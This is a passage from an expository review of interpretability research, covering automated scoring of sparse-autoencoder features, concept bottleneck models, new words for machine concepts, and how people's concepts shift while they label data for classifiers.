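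Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (just under 2 per cent) had 0.2 or less. Most high-scoring features therefore did respond to similar text, but someone who used one of the 23 to detect harmful requests could miss at least four out of five.

The new passages might have been bad imitations, so human annotators compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, close to the 83 per cent for real examples. Tian and colleagues had already excluded almost 80 per cent of the features they sampled, because they were too rare or did not respond reliably to shortened examples. The problem may be more or less common among those features.

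Liu and colleagues' method includes a score that would reveal such failures. A language model writes some texts that fit the description and others that fall just outside it. If A is the share of fitting texts that activate the feature and B is the share of near misses that don't, the score is

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

A feature that rejects every near miss but responds to only 20 per cent of the texts that fit the description scores 0.33. A low score doesn't show whether the problem is the description or the feature, so Tian and colleagues didn't use descriptions.

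### Comparing features with concepts that people have labelled

Researchers can also start from images that people have already labelled. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that are active on the images that people had given a particular label, such as "striped belly" for birds. One concept can be split between several features, so the algorithm can combine features and count the concept as present when any of them is active.

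They measured the match with the F₁ score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected images that have the label) and recall (the share of labelled images that are selected). Suppose 20 of 100 birds have striped bellies. One feature is active on 12 of them and no other birds, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F₁ is 0.75. A second feature is active on six of the remaining eight and on two birds without striped bellies. Together, the two features select 20 birds, 18 of them correctly, and F₁ rises to 0.9.

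A feature could match a label for the wrong reason. For example, a feature matched to "striped belly" might respond to branches, if birds with striped bellies usually sit on them. Klotz and colleagues therefore created pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, and tested whether the matched features became active when the attribute was added and inactive when it was removed. Autoencoders with more features matched the labels better but tended to do worse on this test.

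The researchers also scored autoencoders with random weights, which have learned nothing. Only their own two measures reliably gave trained autoencoders higher scores than untrained ones. Chen cites Heap and colleagues, who similarly found that automated scores did not distinguish trained language models from random ones.

This approach needs no new answers from people, and it tests features against concepts that people use. But it can recognise only concepts that someone has labelled. A feature for an unlabelled pattern would get no credit, even if people understood it immediately.

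### Does a high score predict usefulness?

People often want to understand features so they can use them to change a model's behaviour. Steering does this by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. For example, steering with a cake feature might make the model write about cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and tested whether those with higher detection scores were better for steering. A language model graded the steered text on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

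The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of autoencoders is in the same order in both rankings and −1 when every pair is reversed. The result was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs. The relationship was strongest for the autoencoders with the fewest active features. When they selected the features with the largest effect on the model's next word, the relationship between interpretability and the gain in steering fell to about zero.

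Steering depends on what a feature does to the output, while a detection score is about what activates the feature. Liu and colleagues found that a feature's activations and its effect on the output had different meanings for 70.7 per cent of the features for which they had reliable descriptions of both. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to choose features for steering by detection scores alone, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong as measures of interpretability.

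### What an automated score should be checked against

An automated score should first be higher than the score that any simple rule ignoring the description gets on the same passages. It should also fall sharply when the descriptions are shuffled, and be lower for untrained networks. These checks take few resources and need no people. The tests should include near misses and new examples of the concept, so that a feature can't score well just because the inactive passages are unrelated to the concept.

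The next step is to find out whether people can use the descriptions. Jin and colleagues' participants wrote their own, so their study doesn't test this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the explanation's utility:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people predict a feature correctly 90 per cent of the time with a description and 85 per cent without it, the description adds only five percentage points. An automated score can replace people to the extent that it predicts this gain for features and people not used to develop it. The comparison should also account for how much people agree with one another, as Zimmermann and colleagues did when they estimated the highest correlation their score could reach.

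Their score is the best candidate to replace people, though only for the image task it was tested on. Scores for language-model features are useful for discarding descriptions that clearly fail, but not for choosing between two descriptions that score 0.92 and 0.93. If developers start training models to raise a score, people need to check it again, even if it was well tested before.

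## How can people give a model the concepts it should use?

Instead of describing a network's features after training, researchers can decide beforehand which concepts a model must use. A concept bottleneck model makes each prediction in two steps. It first predicts a short list of concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a patient has anxiety, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

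$$c = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(c)$$

Here x is the raw data, c is the list of concepts, and ŷ is the answer. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) attributes the neural-network version to Koh and colleagues, who trained it on data in which people had already labelled the concepts.

A person can follow and correct the second step without knowing the thousands of codes in a medical record. *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, a closely related paper, describes a model that predicts whether a patient with depression will get an antipsychotic drug. The model adds 0.704 for insomnia and 0.589 for anxiety, and subtracts 0.231 for being overweight. The total, plus a constant, is the logarithm of the odds that the patient gets the drug, so anxiety multiplies those odds by e^0.589, or about 1.8. If the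 model wrongly marks a patient as having anxiety, a psychiatrist can change that entry from 1 to 0, which divides the odds by about 1.8.

A drawback of the bottleneck is that information the concepts leave out can't affect the answer. Some models avoid this by passing on probabilities instead of yes or no. The difference between 0.91 and 0.97 for "anxiety" could then carry other information about the patient. Researchers call this leakage. It improves the predictions, but the concept no longer means only what its name suggests.

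A concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced, tests whether a finished network is sensitive to a concept. A person supplies examples of the concept and examples without it, and a linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The classifier's weights form a vector, v, that points from the examples without the concept towards those with it. If z is the network's activations for an input and h(z) is its score for some answer, the sensitivity is

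$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(z + \epsilon v) - h(z)}{\epsilon}$$

A positive S means a small step towards the concept raises the score. Suppose someone suspects that a pneumonia detector relies on a hospital's label in the corner of X-rays. They could collect images with and without the label, compute v, and check whether S is usually positive for the answer "pneumonia".

### What labelled examples leave open

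Both methods normally learn a concept from labelled examples, and the same examples can fit several concepts. Suppose a psychiatrist labels ten patients as anxious and ten as not anxious. All ten anxious patients happen to sleep badly, and none of the others do. "Has anxiety" and "sleeps badly" then both fit all 20 labels. The labels don't show which one the psychiatrist meant, and the two concepts give different answers for a patient who sleeps badly but isn't anxious. More labels help only if they include such patients. Similarly, if every X-ray with the label came from a machine that produces darker images, the vector might represent darkness.

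The psychiatrist in this example made no mistakes and had a fixed idea of anxiety, but people's ideas can also change while they label. The problem is harder to notice when the classifier is a neural network, because the psychiatrist can't see which rule it has learned. Lage and Doshi-Velez point out that labelling a patient can mean reading a whole medical record, which takes far longer than labelling an image.

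They give an example of what even a readable classifier can learn from labels. It learned three concepts from labelled restaurants on the review website Yelp, using the words in their reviews. The five words with the largest weights for pleasant ambience were "cozy", "comfortable", "garbage", "receipt" and "macdonalds". The last three may well help to predict pleasant ambience, perhaps by counting against a restaurant, but nobody would use them to explain what ambience is.

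### Asking about features instead of cases

Lage and Doshi-Velez's alternative is to ask people which features belong to a concept. The definitions form a matrix, A, with a row for each feature and a column for each concept. An entry is 1 if the feature belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. For example:

| Feature | Anxiety | Insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| Clonazepam (a sedative) | 1 | 0 |
| Generalised anxiety | 1 | 0 |
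| Other insomnia | 0 | 1 |

If x_i is the number of times feature i appears in a patient's record, the patient has concept j when

$$\sum_i A_{ij}\, x_i \ge 1$$

One occurrence of any listed feature is enough to meet the definition. Doctors often write definitions like this by hand, though usually with a higher threshold. They can easily name one or two obvious codes but find it hard to think of all the others.

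The user therefore starts each concept with a single feature, and the system proposes more. The user accepts or rejects each proposal, so the final definition contains only features they have approved. If they accept a feature, the system sets its entry in A to 1 and refits f, a logistic regression that predicts the answer from the concepts. If they reject it, A stays the same.

The system chooses its proposals using two scores. The predictive score is the accuracy the whole model would have if the feature joined the concept, without refitting f. The intuitiveness score estimates whether the user will accept the feature, on the assumption that people treat similar features alike. Two features are similar if they tend to appear in the same records. Their Jaccard similarity, in its simplest form, is the number of patients with both divided by the number with at least one. If a is a feature's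 total similarity to features the user has accepted for the concept, and r its total similarity to those they have rejected, the probability of acceptance works out as

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - r)/2}}$$

The system combines the scores by taking the k features with the highest predictive scores and proposing the one the user is most likely to accept. In the main experiments, k was 5 per cent of all the features.

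Suppose a psychiatrist starts the concept "anxiety" with clonazepam and "insomnia" with trazodone, a drug often given for sleep. The system initially treats the starting feature of each concept as rejected for the others. The current model is right 58 per cent of the time. Adding "other insomnia" to the anxiety concept would raise this to 59.3 per cent, and adding "generalised anxiety" would raise it to 58.9 per cent. No other code would help as much, so with k equal to 2, these two are the candidates. If "generalised anxiety" has a similarity of 0.30 to clonazepam and 0.10 to trazodone, and "other insomnia" has similarities of 0.15 and 0.35, the probability of acceptance is 0.52 for "generalised anxiety" and 0.48 for "other insomnia". The system therefore proposes "generalised anxiety" first, and the psychiatrist accepts it.

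If the system later proposes "other insomnia", the psychiatrist rejects it, even though it would improve the predictions. If the definition included that code, a patient who only slept badly would count as anxious, and the weight on "anxiety" would partly measure the effect of poor sleep. The rejection also makes the system less likely to propose codes that often appear with "other insomnia".

Lage and Doshi-Velez used artificial data to show why the system needs both scores. Each concept had two groups of features that rarely occurred together, like the codes for type I and type II diabetes. Using the intuitiveness score alone, the system could complete one group but could not find the other. Using the predictive score alone, it found the second group but also kept proposing features from a different concept that had the same effect on the answer. With four proposals per concept, the combined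 method classified 99.4 per cent of cases correctly on the concepts, against 97.8 per cent for the predictive score and 89.2 per cent for the intuitiveness score.

### Results with a simulated user

The main experiments used two real datasets. One contained reviews of about 7,500 restaurants, and the task was to predict whether a restaurant's average rating was good or bad. The other contained the records of about 9,800 patients with depression, and the task was to predict whether they would get an antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. Guessing would be right half the time on both. Each interactive method got ten answers per concept, and the researchers averaged the results over 25 sets of starting features.

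| Method | Restaurants: concepts | Restaurants: ratings | Patients: concepts | Patients: prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging features | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.606 |
| Labelling cases | 0.612 | 0.753 | 0.598 | 0.581 |
| Guiding a topic model | 0.596 | 0.811 | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| Random forest, no concepts | – | 0.935 | – | 0.670 |

The model's concepts matched the intended ones much better when people judged features than when they labelled restaurants or patients, and its predictions were slightly better too. Lage and Doshi-Velez cite an earlier finding that people label a feature in a fraction of the time they take to label a case, so the advantage per hour of a person's time would probably be larger.

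But a program, not a person, gave all of these answers. The first author had written a list of features for each concept, with advice from a psychiatrist on the medical ones, and the program accepted any proposed feature that was on the list, so its answers were immediate and always correct. The true concepts were also lists of features, which is the form this method learns, whereas the method that used labelled cases had to infer the list from the labels. That method also chose the cases whose labels would most improve the final prediction, which isn't necessarily the best way to learn a concept. The results show that judging features works very well if a person's concept is a list of features and they know what belongs on it.

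Real users may accept a feature that sounds right but makes the definition worse. Lorazepam is a common drug for anxiety, but doctors also give it for seizures, so a definition that includes it will count some patients who aren't anxious. A user might miss this problem when judging the word "lorazepam" but would notice it in those patients' records. Labelled cases could therefore still help people check a definition after they have built it from features.

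### One psychiatrist uses the system

*Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations* includes a test with one real user, a practising psychiatrist with experience evaluating machine learning models. The psychiatrist judged ten proposals each for insomnia, anxiety and overweight. When questioned afterwards, the psychiatrist described most decisions as "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model". Some proposals were irrelevant, such as a skin condition for insomnia, but the psychiatrist found this tolerable, having expected the system to explore.

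The psychiatrist found it difficult to judge proposed features that were clearly related to a concept but might not belong to it, such as group psychotherapy for "anxiety" and type II diabetes for "overweight". The resulting model's definition of "overweight" includes type II diabetes, a diabetes drug, a glucose test and high blood fats, along with obesity. A thin patient with diabetes could therefore count as overweight. Each addition is understandable, but together they describe something closer to poor metabolic health. The interview shows that an expert can use the system, but it included no comparison with another method and no independent measure of what the psychiatrist meant, so it does not show that the definitions are accurate.

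The paper's own simulations, which used a different setup from Lage and Doshi-Velez's, compared versions with and without the user's rejections. On the patient data, the version that accepted every proposal predicted prescriptions with an accuracy of 0.648, compared with 0.604 when the user could reject proposals. But its accuracy on the concepts fell from 0.811 to 0.634, because without rejections the system changes the concepts to whatever predicts best.

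### When the model's concepts have no name

In Lage and Doshi-Velez's experiments, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and uses no concepts, predicted restaurant ratings far better than any of the concept-based methods. Some of the difference probably comes from patterns that nobody had named. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this problem is general. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a shared word like "sentiment" refers to different things for each. Their best-known example of a concept that only the machine had is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players and helped AlphaGo win.

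They propose inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. They think new words would also discourage wishful thinking. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have reminded them that the unit might differ from what people mean by sentiment.

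One objection to new words is that a long description in existing words can express any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome to use and combine. Without the word "house", we could not easily form "houseboat". Their claim is therefore weaker than the title suggests, because it means that existing words are inconvenient rather than inadequate. Names also have a drawback, since people in the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues were slower when the rules named a combination of conditions than when the rules spelled it out. A word that people use for years may still be worth the effort of learning.

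Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once machines outperform people, since better performance may depend on concepts we lack. Neither side has shown much evidence for its prediction.

Hewitt and colleagues teach a language model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the word with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, it behaves as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

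In one test, researchers asked a model called Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had about a 20 per cent chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Guessing uniformly would give a 69 per cent chance after ten guesses. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied. Another new word was meant to capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer. Gemma rated its "extremely [new word]" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and its "extremely not [new word]" answers 3.2. This shows that Gemma can use the word, but not that a person learned from the word what Gemma considers good.

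### Asking a model what a new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested seven new words more thoroughly, for concepts such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They measured how far each word moved Gemma's behaviour from its default towards the training examples. Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences by default, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of this gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. The seven words closed 92 per cent of the gap on average, though the word for long answers closed only 36 per cent. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model, could also learn concepts quite well from ten examples in the prompt, so new embeddings may be less necessary for such models.

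The researchers then asked Gemma to describe the words in English and put each description into the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, so most captured what the word did to the model. Single-word synonyms were much less effective, but a synonym can work on a model even if it makes no sense to a person. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word, though no English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 to 4.

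The word "lack" accurately predicts the model's behaviour but sounds wrong, which is the reverse of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. The researchers scored the results by counting words and sentences or by using a language model as a judge, so they tested whether the words control a model, not whether people understand them.

### Teaching people the model's concepts

The alternative is to change what the person knows. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, argues that research on the insides of neural networks focuses mainly on faithfulness and too little on the person receiving the explanation. Ayonrinde proposes concept enrichment, which uses the model's representations to teach people new and useful concepts, and analyses two versions of it, pre-explanation learning and mechanistic Socratic explanation.

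The closest experiment comes from chess and tests neither version directly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any person. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, as in a concept activation vector, but took the examples from AlphaZero's own search instead of from people. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse one it had considered, and looked for the vector v with the smallest total size that satisfied

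$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and worse lines. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and if it contained information missing from human games.

They then showed four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, chess puzzles that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's solutions. In one position, most players would attack the enemy king at once with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to prepare play on the other side of the board. The results suggest that the grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues didn't name the concepts, which they say are difficult to label without oversimplifying. The study is evidence that people can learn some machine concepts from examples alone, although four of the best players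 in the world are not typical learners.

People may be unable to understand some of the concepts a model uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a concept alien if it matters to a model's behaviour but no explanation could make people understand it. The paper conjectures that neural networks have few or no alien concepts, but leaves it to others to prove or refute this. The chess study can't settle the question because, before the grandmasters saw any puzzles, the researchers discarded every concept they couldn't teach to another AI system.

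## How can a person's vague concept be made definite?

Concept bottleneck models and concept activation vectors assume that someone already knows what each concept covers. But people often work this out only while going through examples. A psychiatrist labelling records for "anxiety" might at first accept every patient who takes a sedative, notice twenty records later that many people take sedatives to sleep, and become stricter. Her early and late labels then follow different concepts, and a classifier trained on all of them may match neither. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this change "concept evolution".

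### How far labels move

In an experiment reported in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave 81.7 per cent of the pages the same label both times and changed the label on about 37 pages.

Some of those changes could have been carelessness, and a test of symmetry helps to tell. Suppose an expert moves b pages from "yes" to "no" and c pages from "no" to "yes". With two labels, the test computes

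$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Random slips should move about as many pages in one direction as in the other. If the 37 changes split 19 to 18, the test statistic is 0.03. If they split 29 to 8, it is 11.9, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, and the expert has probably become stricter. Labels changed significantly for six of the nine experts. The test can miss a change of concept, since an expert who starts accepting blogs and rejecting the same number of posters would appear to have made random slips. It also can't show whether the experts changed their minds because of the pages or had forgotten where they drew the line a month earlier.

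### Sorting first and deciding later

Structured labelling lets a person group similar examples and relabel them together. Suppose she is sorting pages into "cat" and "not cat" and reaches a page of cat posters. With an ordinary labelling tool, she has to decide at once, and will struggle to find the page again if she later changes her mind. With structured labelling, she can put the page in a named group within either category and add later poster pages to it. If she decides that posters don't count, she can move the whole group to "not cat", which relabels every page in it. She can also split or merge groups. An assisted version recommends a group for each new page and shows her similar pages.

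People revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with ordinary labelling. They also preferred it. The extra revisions are a good sign because they bring early labels into line with what the person has since decided. But a person can consistently apply a boundary she would reject after more thought.

In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) use disagreement among crowd workers to find ambiguous cases, so nobody has to write detailed guidelines first. They point out that screening out poor workers doesn't eliminate disagreement, because honest workers can interpret incomplete guidelines differently.

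### Criteria that change with the outputs

Writing the criteria down beforehand doesn't prevent the problem. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners build automatic tests for a language model that listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and wrote several tests for each criterion. Meanwhile, participants graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the tests that best matched their grades. Each participant had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

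Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output that listed even one item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

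Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this very useful. Another regretted not doing so and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But people who graded first still refined their criteria afterwards.

Drift isn't always an improvement. The participants who replaced "all" with "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. A doctor who sees only long decision trees might similarly start to call the shortest of them interpretable. Trying to be consistent can also lead people to record a standard they no longer hold, as when one participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to match earlier grades.

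The study had no comparison group and nearly everyone worked on the same task, so it is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but it doesn't show how common it is. Participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7 when asked whether the final tests matched their grades. The researchers attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

### From stable concepts to deliberation

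Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agile Deliberation* that two earlier systems for building image classifiers assume people start with a clear and stable concept. In the first, *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), users labelled images in several rounds, and the system chose images that the current classifier was unsure about. Fourteen users built classifiers for subjective concepts, such as "gourmet tuna", in under 30 minutes. The second, Modeling Collaborator (2024), reduced the user's work by having language models expand a concept into a detailed description.

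Wang and colleagues interviewed five professional content moderators and studied 20 definitions written by moderators to see how people handle unclear concepts. The moderators usually split a concept into parts, then looked for images that their definition didn't clearly include or exclude. For "beautiful images", a picture of an industrial site converted into a park led them to ask how to treat mixed scenes. They learned more from such images than from abstract reasoning, but finding them was slow and frustrating, so the Agile Deliberation system looks for these images automatically.

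The method first proposes sub-concepts, each with example images, and the user chooses to include, exclude or ignore each sub-concept. After this stage, one definition of "healthy food" included prepared dishes made mostly of healthy ingredients, such as salads, and healthy drinks, such as smoothies and freshly squeezed juice. It excluded processed food such as pizza and mayonnaise, raw ingredients, and scenes where food wasn't the main subject. An image counts as healthy food if it fits at least one included sub-concept and no excluded ones. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, classifies images using the written definition, so editing the definition changes the classifier.

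The system then looks for borderline images. Agile Modeling would choose images to which the classifier gives a probability near 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues avoid this because a vision-language model can be confident about an image that people find ambiguous, and unsure about one that they find obvious. Their system instead looks for images that expose a gap in the definition's wording:

1. A language model writes search queries for doubtful cases, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressings. The system retrieves 50 to 100 images for each query and groups similar images.
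2. It picks a group, favouring those where the user has often disagreed with the classifier or explained a label, and takes 25 images from it.
3. For each image, a model gives its own classification, supposes that the user would disagree, and describes in one sentence what the definition leaves unclear.
4. The user sees at least five images with similar descriptions, so that each round is about a single question.

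### Two rounds of "healthy food"

Suppose the first round is about creamy dressings. A salad with mayonnaise counts as a healthy dish under the starting definition but contains an excluded food, so the classifier should reject it. The user sees the classifier's answer and explanation, labels each image, and gives a short reason where she disagrees. In an example from Wang and colleagues, her reason is that one salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be acceptable.

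A language model turns the user's reasons into five revised definitions. The system keeps the three that best fit the labels from this round, then chooses the one that best fits all the labels so far:

$$d_{t+1} = \arg\max_{d \in C_t} F_1(f_d, L_t)$$

Here C_t is the set of revised definitions, f_d is the classifier that uses definition d, and L_t contains every label the user has given. F₁ again combines precision and recall. Suppose the user has labelled ten images as healthy. A definition that excludes all creamy dressings selects seven images, all of them correct, for an F₁ of 0.82. Another excludes only heavy dressings and selects ten images, nine of them correct, for an F₁ of 0.90. The system chooses the second definition, which the user can then edit.

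The next round might be about sweet fruit juice, another of the sample queries. The starting definition includes freshly squeezed juice and doesn't mention sugar. If the user accepts plain orange juice but rejects a glass topped with syrup, one revised definition might exclude added sugar and another might exclude all juice. The first would fit her labels better, because the second would exclude the orange juice she accepted. She would then have answered two questions that the phrase "healthy food" leaves open, although some dressings would still be hard to class as "heavy" or "light".

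### What the user sessions measured

Nine people with no professional experience of content moderation each took part in two sessions of about an hour and a half. In one session they used Agile Deliberation, and in the other they searched for borderline images and rewrote the definition themselves, with Modeling Collaborator's description available for reference. One session was about healthy food and the other about "paid to play", meaning clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment.

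After working on the definition for about 45 minutes, participants labelled 200 new images, and the researchers used these labels to test the classifiers. They also tested a zero-shot classifier, which used only the short description that participants had started with.

| System and concept | Zero-shot F₁ | Modeling Collaborator F₁ | F₁ of participants' own definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile Deliberation, paid to play | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
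| Agile Deliberation, healthy food | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Manual, paid to play | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Manual, healthy food | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Agile Deliberation outperformed the zero-shot classifier by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed Modeling Collaborator's automatic decomposition by 7.5 points, though the rounded scores in the table differ by 7.

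Because participants labelled the test images after deliberating, these gains show that the final definition captured what they meant at the end of the session better than the starting description did. They don't show that it captured what participants meant at the beginning, or that their concept had improved. Participants also saw the classifier's answers and explanations during the session. If these influenced their idea of healthy food, the classifier's answers would have matched their labels more often even if it had learned nothing from them.

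The reported advantage of more than 3 points over manual deliberation is much weaker evidence. It compares each group's improvement over its own zero-shot score. For paid to play, the gains were 11 points with Agile Deliberation and 8 with manual deliberation, from groups that averaged fewer than five people. For healthy food, the difference was 13 points, but the manual group's zero-shot score was already 0.82, which left much less room to improve. When the researchers gave the paid-to-play definitions to two other vision-language models, the manual definitions produced larger gains, 15 and 12 points, compared with 6 and 10 for the Agile Deliberation definitions.

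All the participants preferred Agile Deliberation to searching by hand, and they reported less effort and stress with it. When searching by hand, they tried 7.3 queries on average and often stuck to one kind of ambiguity. One participant said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions". But they rated their success in expressing the concept only slightly higher with Agile Deliberation (5.56 compared with 5.11), and rated the ease of writing a comprehensive definition about the same.

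The definitions were also far from complete. For healthy food, the precision of the final classifiers in the Agile Deliberation group averaged 0.44, so participants rejected more than half of the images the classifiers accepted. The definitions may have left too much out, the model may have misapplied them, or participants may not have followed their own definitions. Asking other people to label images using the same definitions would help separate these explanations.

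### Updating labels after a definition changes

Agile Deliberation chooses the definition that best fits all the labels so far, giving labels from the first round as much weight as those from the latest. This is sensible while the user is only adding detail, but the method can choose the wrong definition if she changes her mind.

Suppose a user has labelled 12 images as healthy, five of them sweet juices. She then decides that sweet juice is unhealthy and labels five new images of it as unhealthy. A definition that excludes sweet juice selects seven of the 12 images labelled healthy and no others, for an F₁ of 0.74. A definition that includes it selects all 12 and the five new ones, for an F₁ of 0.83. If both definitions reach the final comparison, the system will choose the one that includes sweet juice, which she now disagrees with. If she first corrects the five old labels, the scores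 become 1 and 0.58, and the system chooses the definition that excludes it.

Checking every old label would be slow, and most won't need to change. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, describes a way to find the ones that do when the concept is an explicit rule. If a bank lowers its threshold for suspicious transactions from 5,000 to 3,000, only transactions above 3,000 and up to 5,000 get a new label. In general, the affected records are

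$$D^{\Delta} = \{\, z \in D : Q_{\text{old}}(z) \neq Q_{\text{new}}(z) \,\}$$

where D is the collection of records and Q(z) is the label that a rule gives to record z.

The system stores each label's provenance, meaning the parts of the rule it depended on. When the rule changes, the system compares the old and new versions and uses the provenance to sort the records. It keeps labels that can't have changed, relabels records for which the new rule gives a definite answer, and sends ambiguous records to people. It then updates the classifier with the new labels and a sample of the unchanged ones, so that the classifier keeps what it had learned correctly.

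In tests on financial, demographic, cybersecurity and graph data, the system found 94.6 per cent of the affected records by rechecking 14.7 per cent of the old ones. Updates took an average of 179 seconds, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining the classifier. The updated classifiers were 92.3 per cent accurate.

This would work well for a doctor who lowers her limit for an interpretable decision tree from nine questions to seven, because a computer can find the trees with eight or nine questions. A computer can't find the affected trees when she changes her mind about what counts as a confusing question. But if she gave a reason for each label, the system could at least ask her again about every tree she rejected as confusing. In structured labelling, people can use named groups to make the same kind of correction by hand.

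### Does deliberation discover a concept or create one?

A user who decides that a light drizzle of cream is acceptable may be describing a standard she already had or setting a new one, just as people sometimes construct a preference while answering questions about it.

Some evidence suggests that people have more definite standards than they express. In Shankar and colleagues' study, every participant had a criterion against hashtags. One didn't want the model to list Nike at all if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike", while another wanted it listed as "Nike", without the symbol. Both got a test that looked for the symbol, and it matched only the second participant's grades. Eight of the nine participants also recognised criteria they wanted among EvalGen's suggestions. However, the first participant worked out the Nike rule only after grading several outputs, and people can mistake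 a reasonable suggestion for something they had wanted all along.

Shankar and colleagues are sceptical that there is a fixed set of correct labels to elicit. They doubt that criteria would stabilise even with more time, because new outputs keep raising new questions. They compare this to the law, where judges refine a standard as new cases come in. This seems right about unusual cases, but a legal standard can still decide many ordinary ones.

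Wang and colleagues' results for "healthy food" may also be a sign of creation. Participants who used Agile Deliberation labelled as healthy only 33 per cent of the images that the zero-shot classifier chose, compared with 73 per cent in the manual group. Both groups started with only the concept's name and a short description. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences between participants, which is plausible with so few people. But a long series of borderline dishes may instead have made the Agile Deliberation group stricter. The figures for "paid to play" were much closer, at 35 and 29 per cent, so any such effect did not extend to every concept.

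Deliberation probably both reveals what a person already believed and leads her to decide questions she had no view on. A person who excludes pizza as soon as the system mentions it is probably reporting a belief she already had. She is much less likely to have already had a view on how much cream makes a salad unhealthy. Her decision about cream is closer to Carnap's explication, and we should judge it by how useful the resulting concept is.

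Experiments could show how much a deliberation session uncovers what people already meant and how much it changes their concept. Participants could label half of the test images before the session and half afterwards. If the final definition predicted the early labels better than the starting description did, it would have captured something they already meant. If it did better only on the later labels, the session would have changed their concept. Labelling the early images might also start people thinking, so another group should label the same images twice without deliberating in between.

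Researchers could also randomize the order of the rounds. If people who saw the creamy salads first accepted many more of them than people who saw the sweet juices first, the boundary would depend partly on the procedure. Researchers could hide the classifier's explanations from some participants to test whether the model influences people's labels. Having people repeat the labeling a month later would be less informative, because they can remember a boundary equally well whether they discovered it or invented it.

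### Deliberating about interpretability

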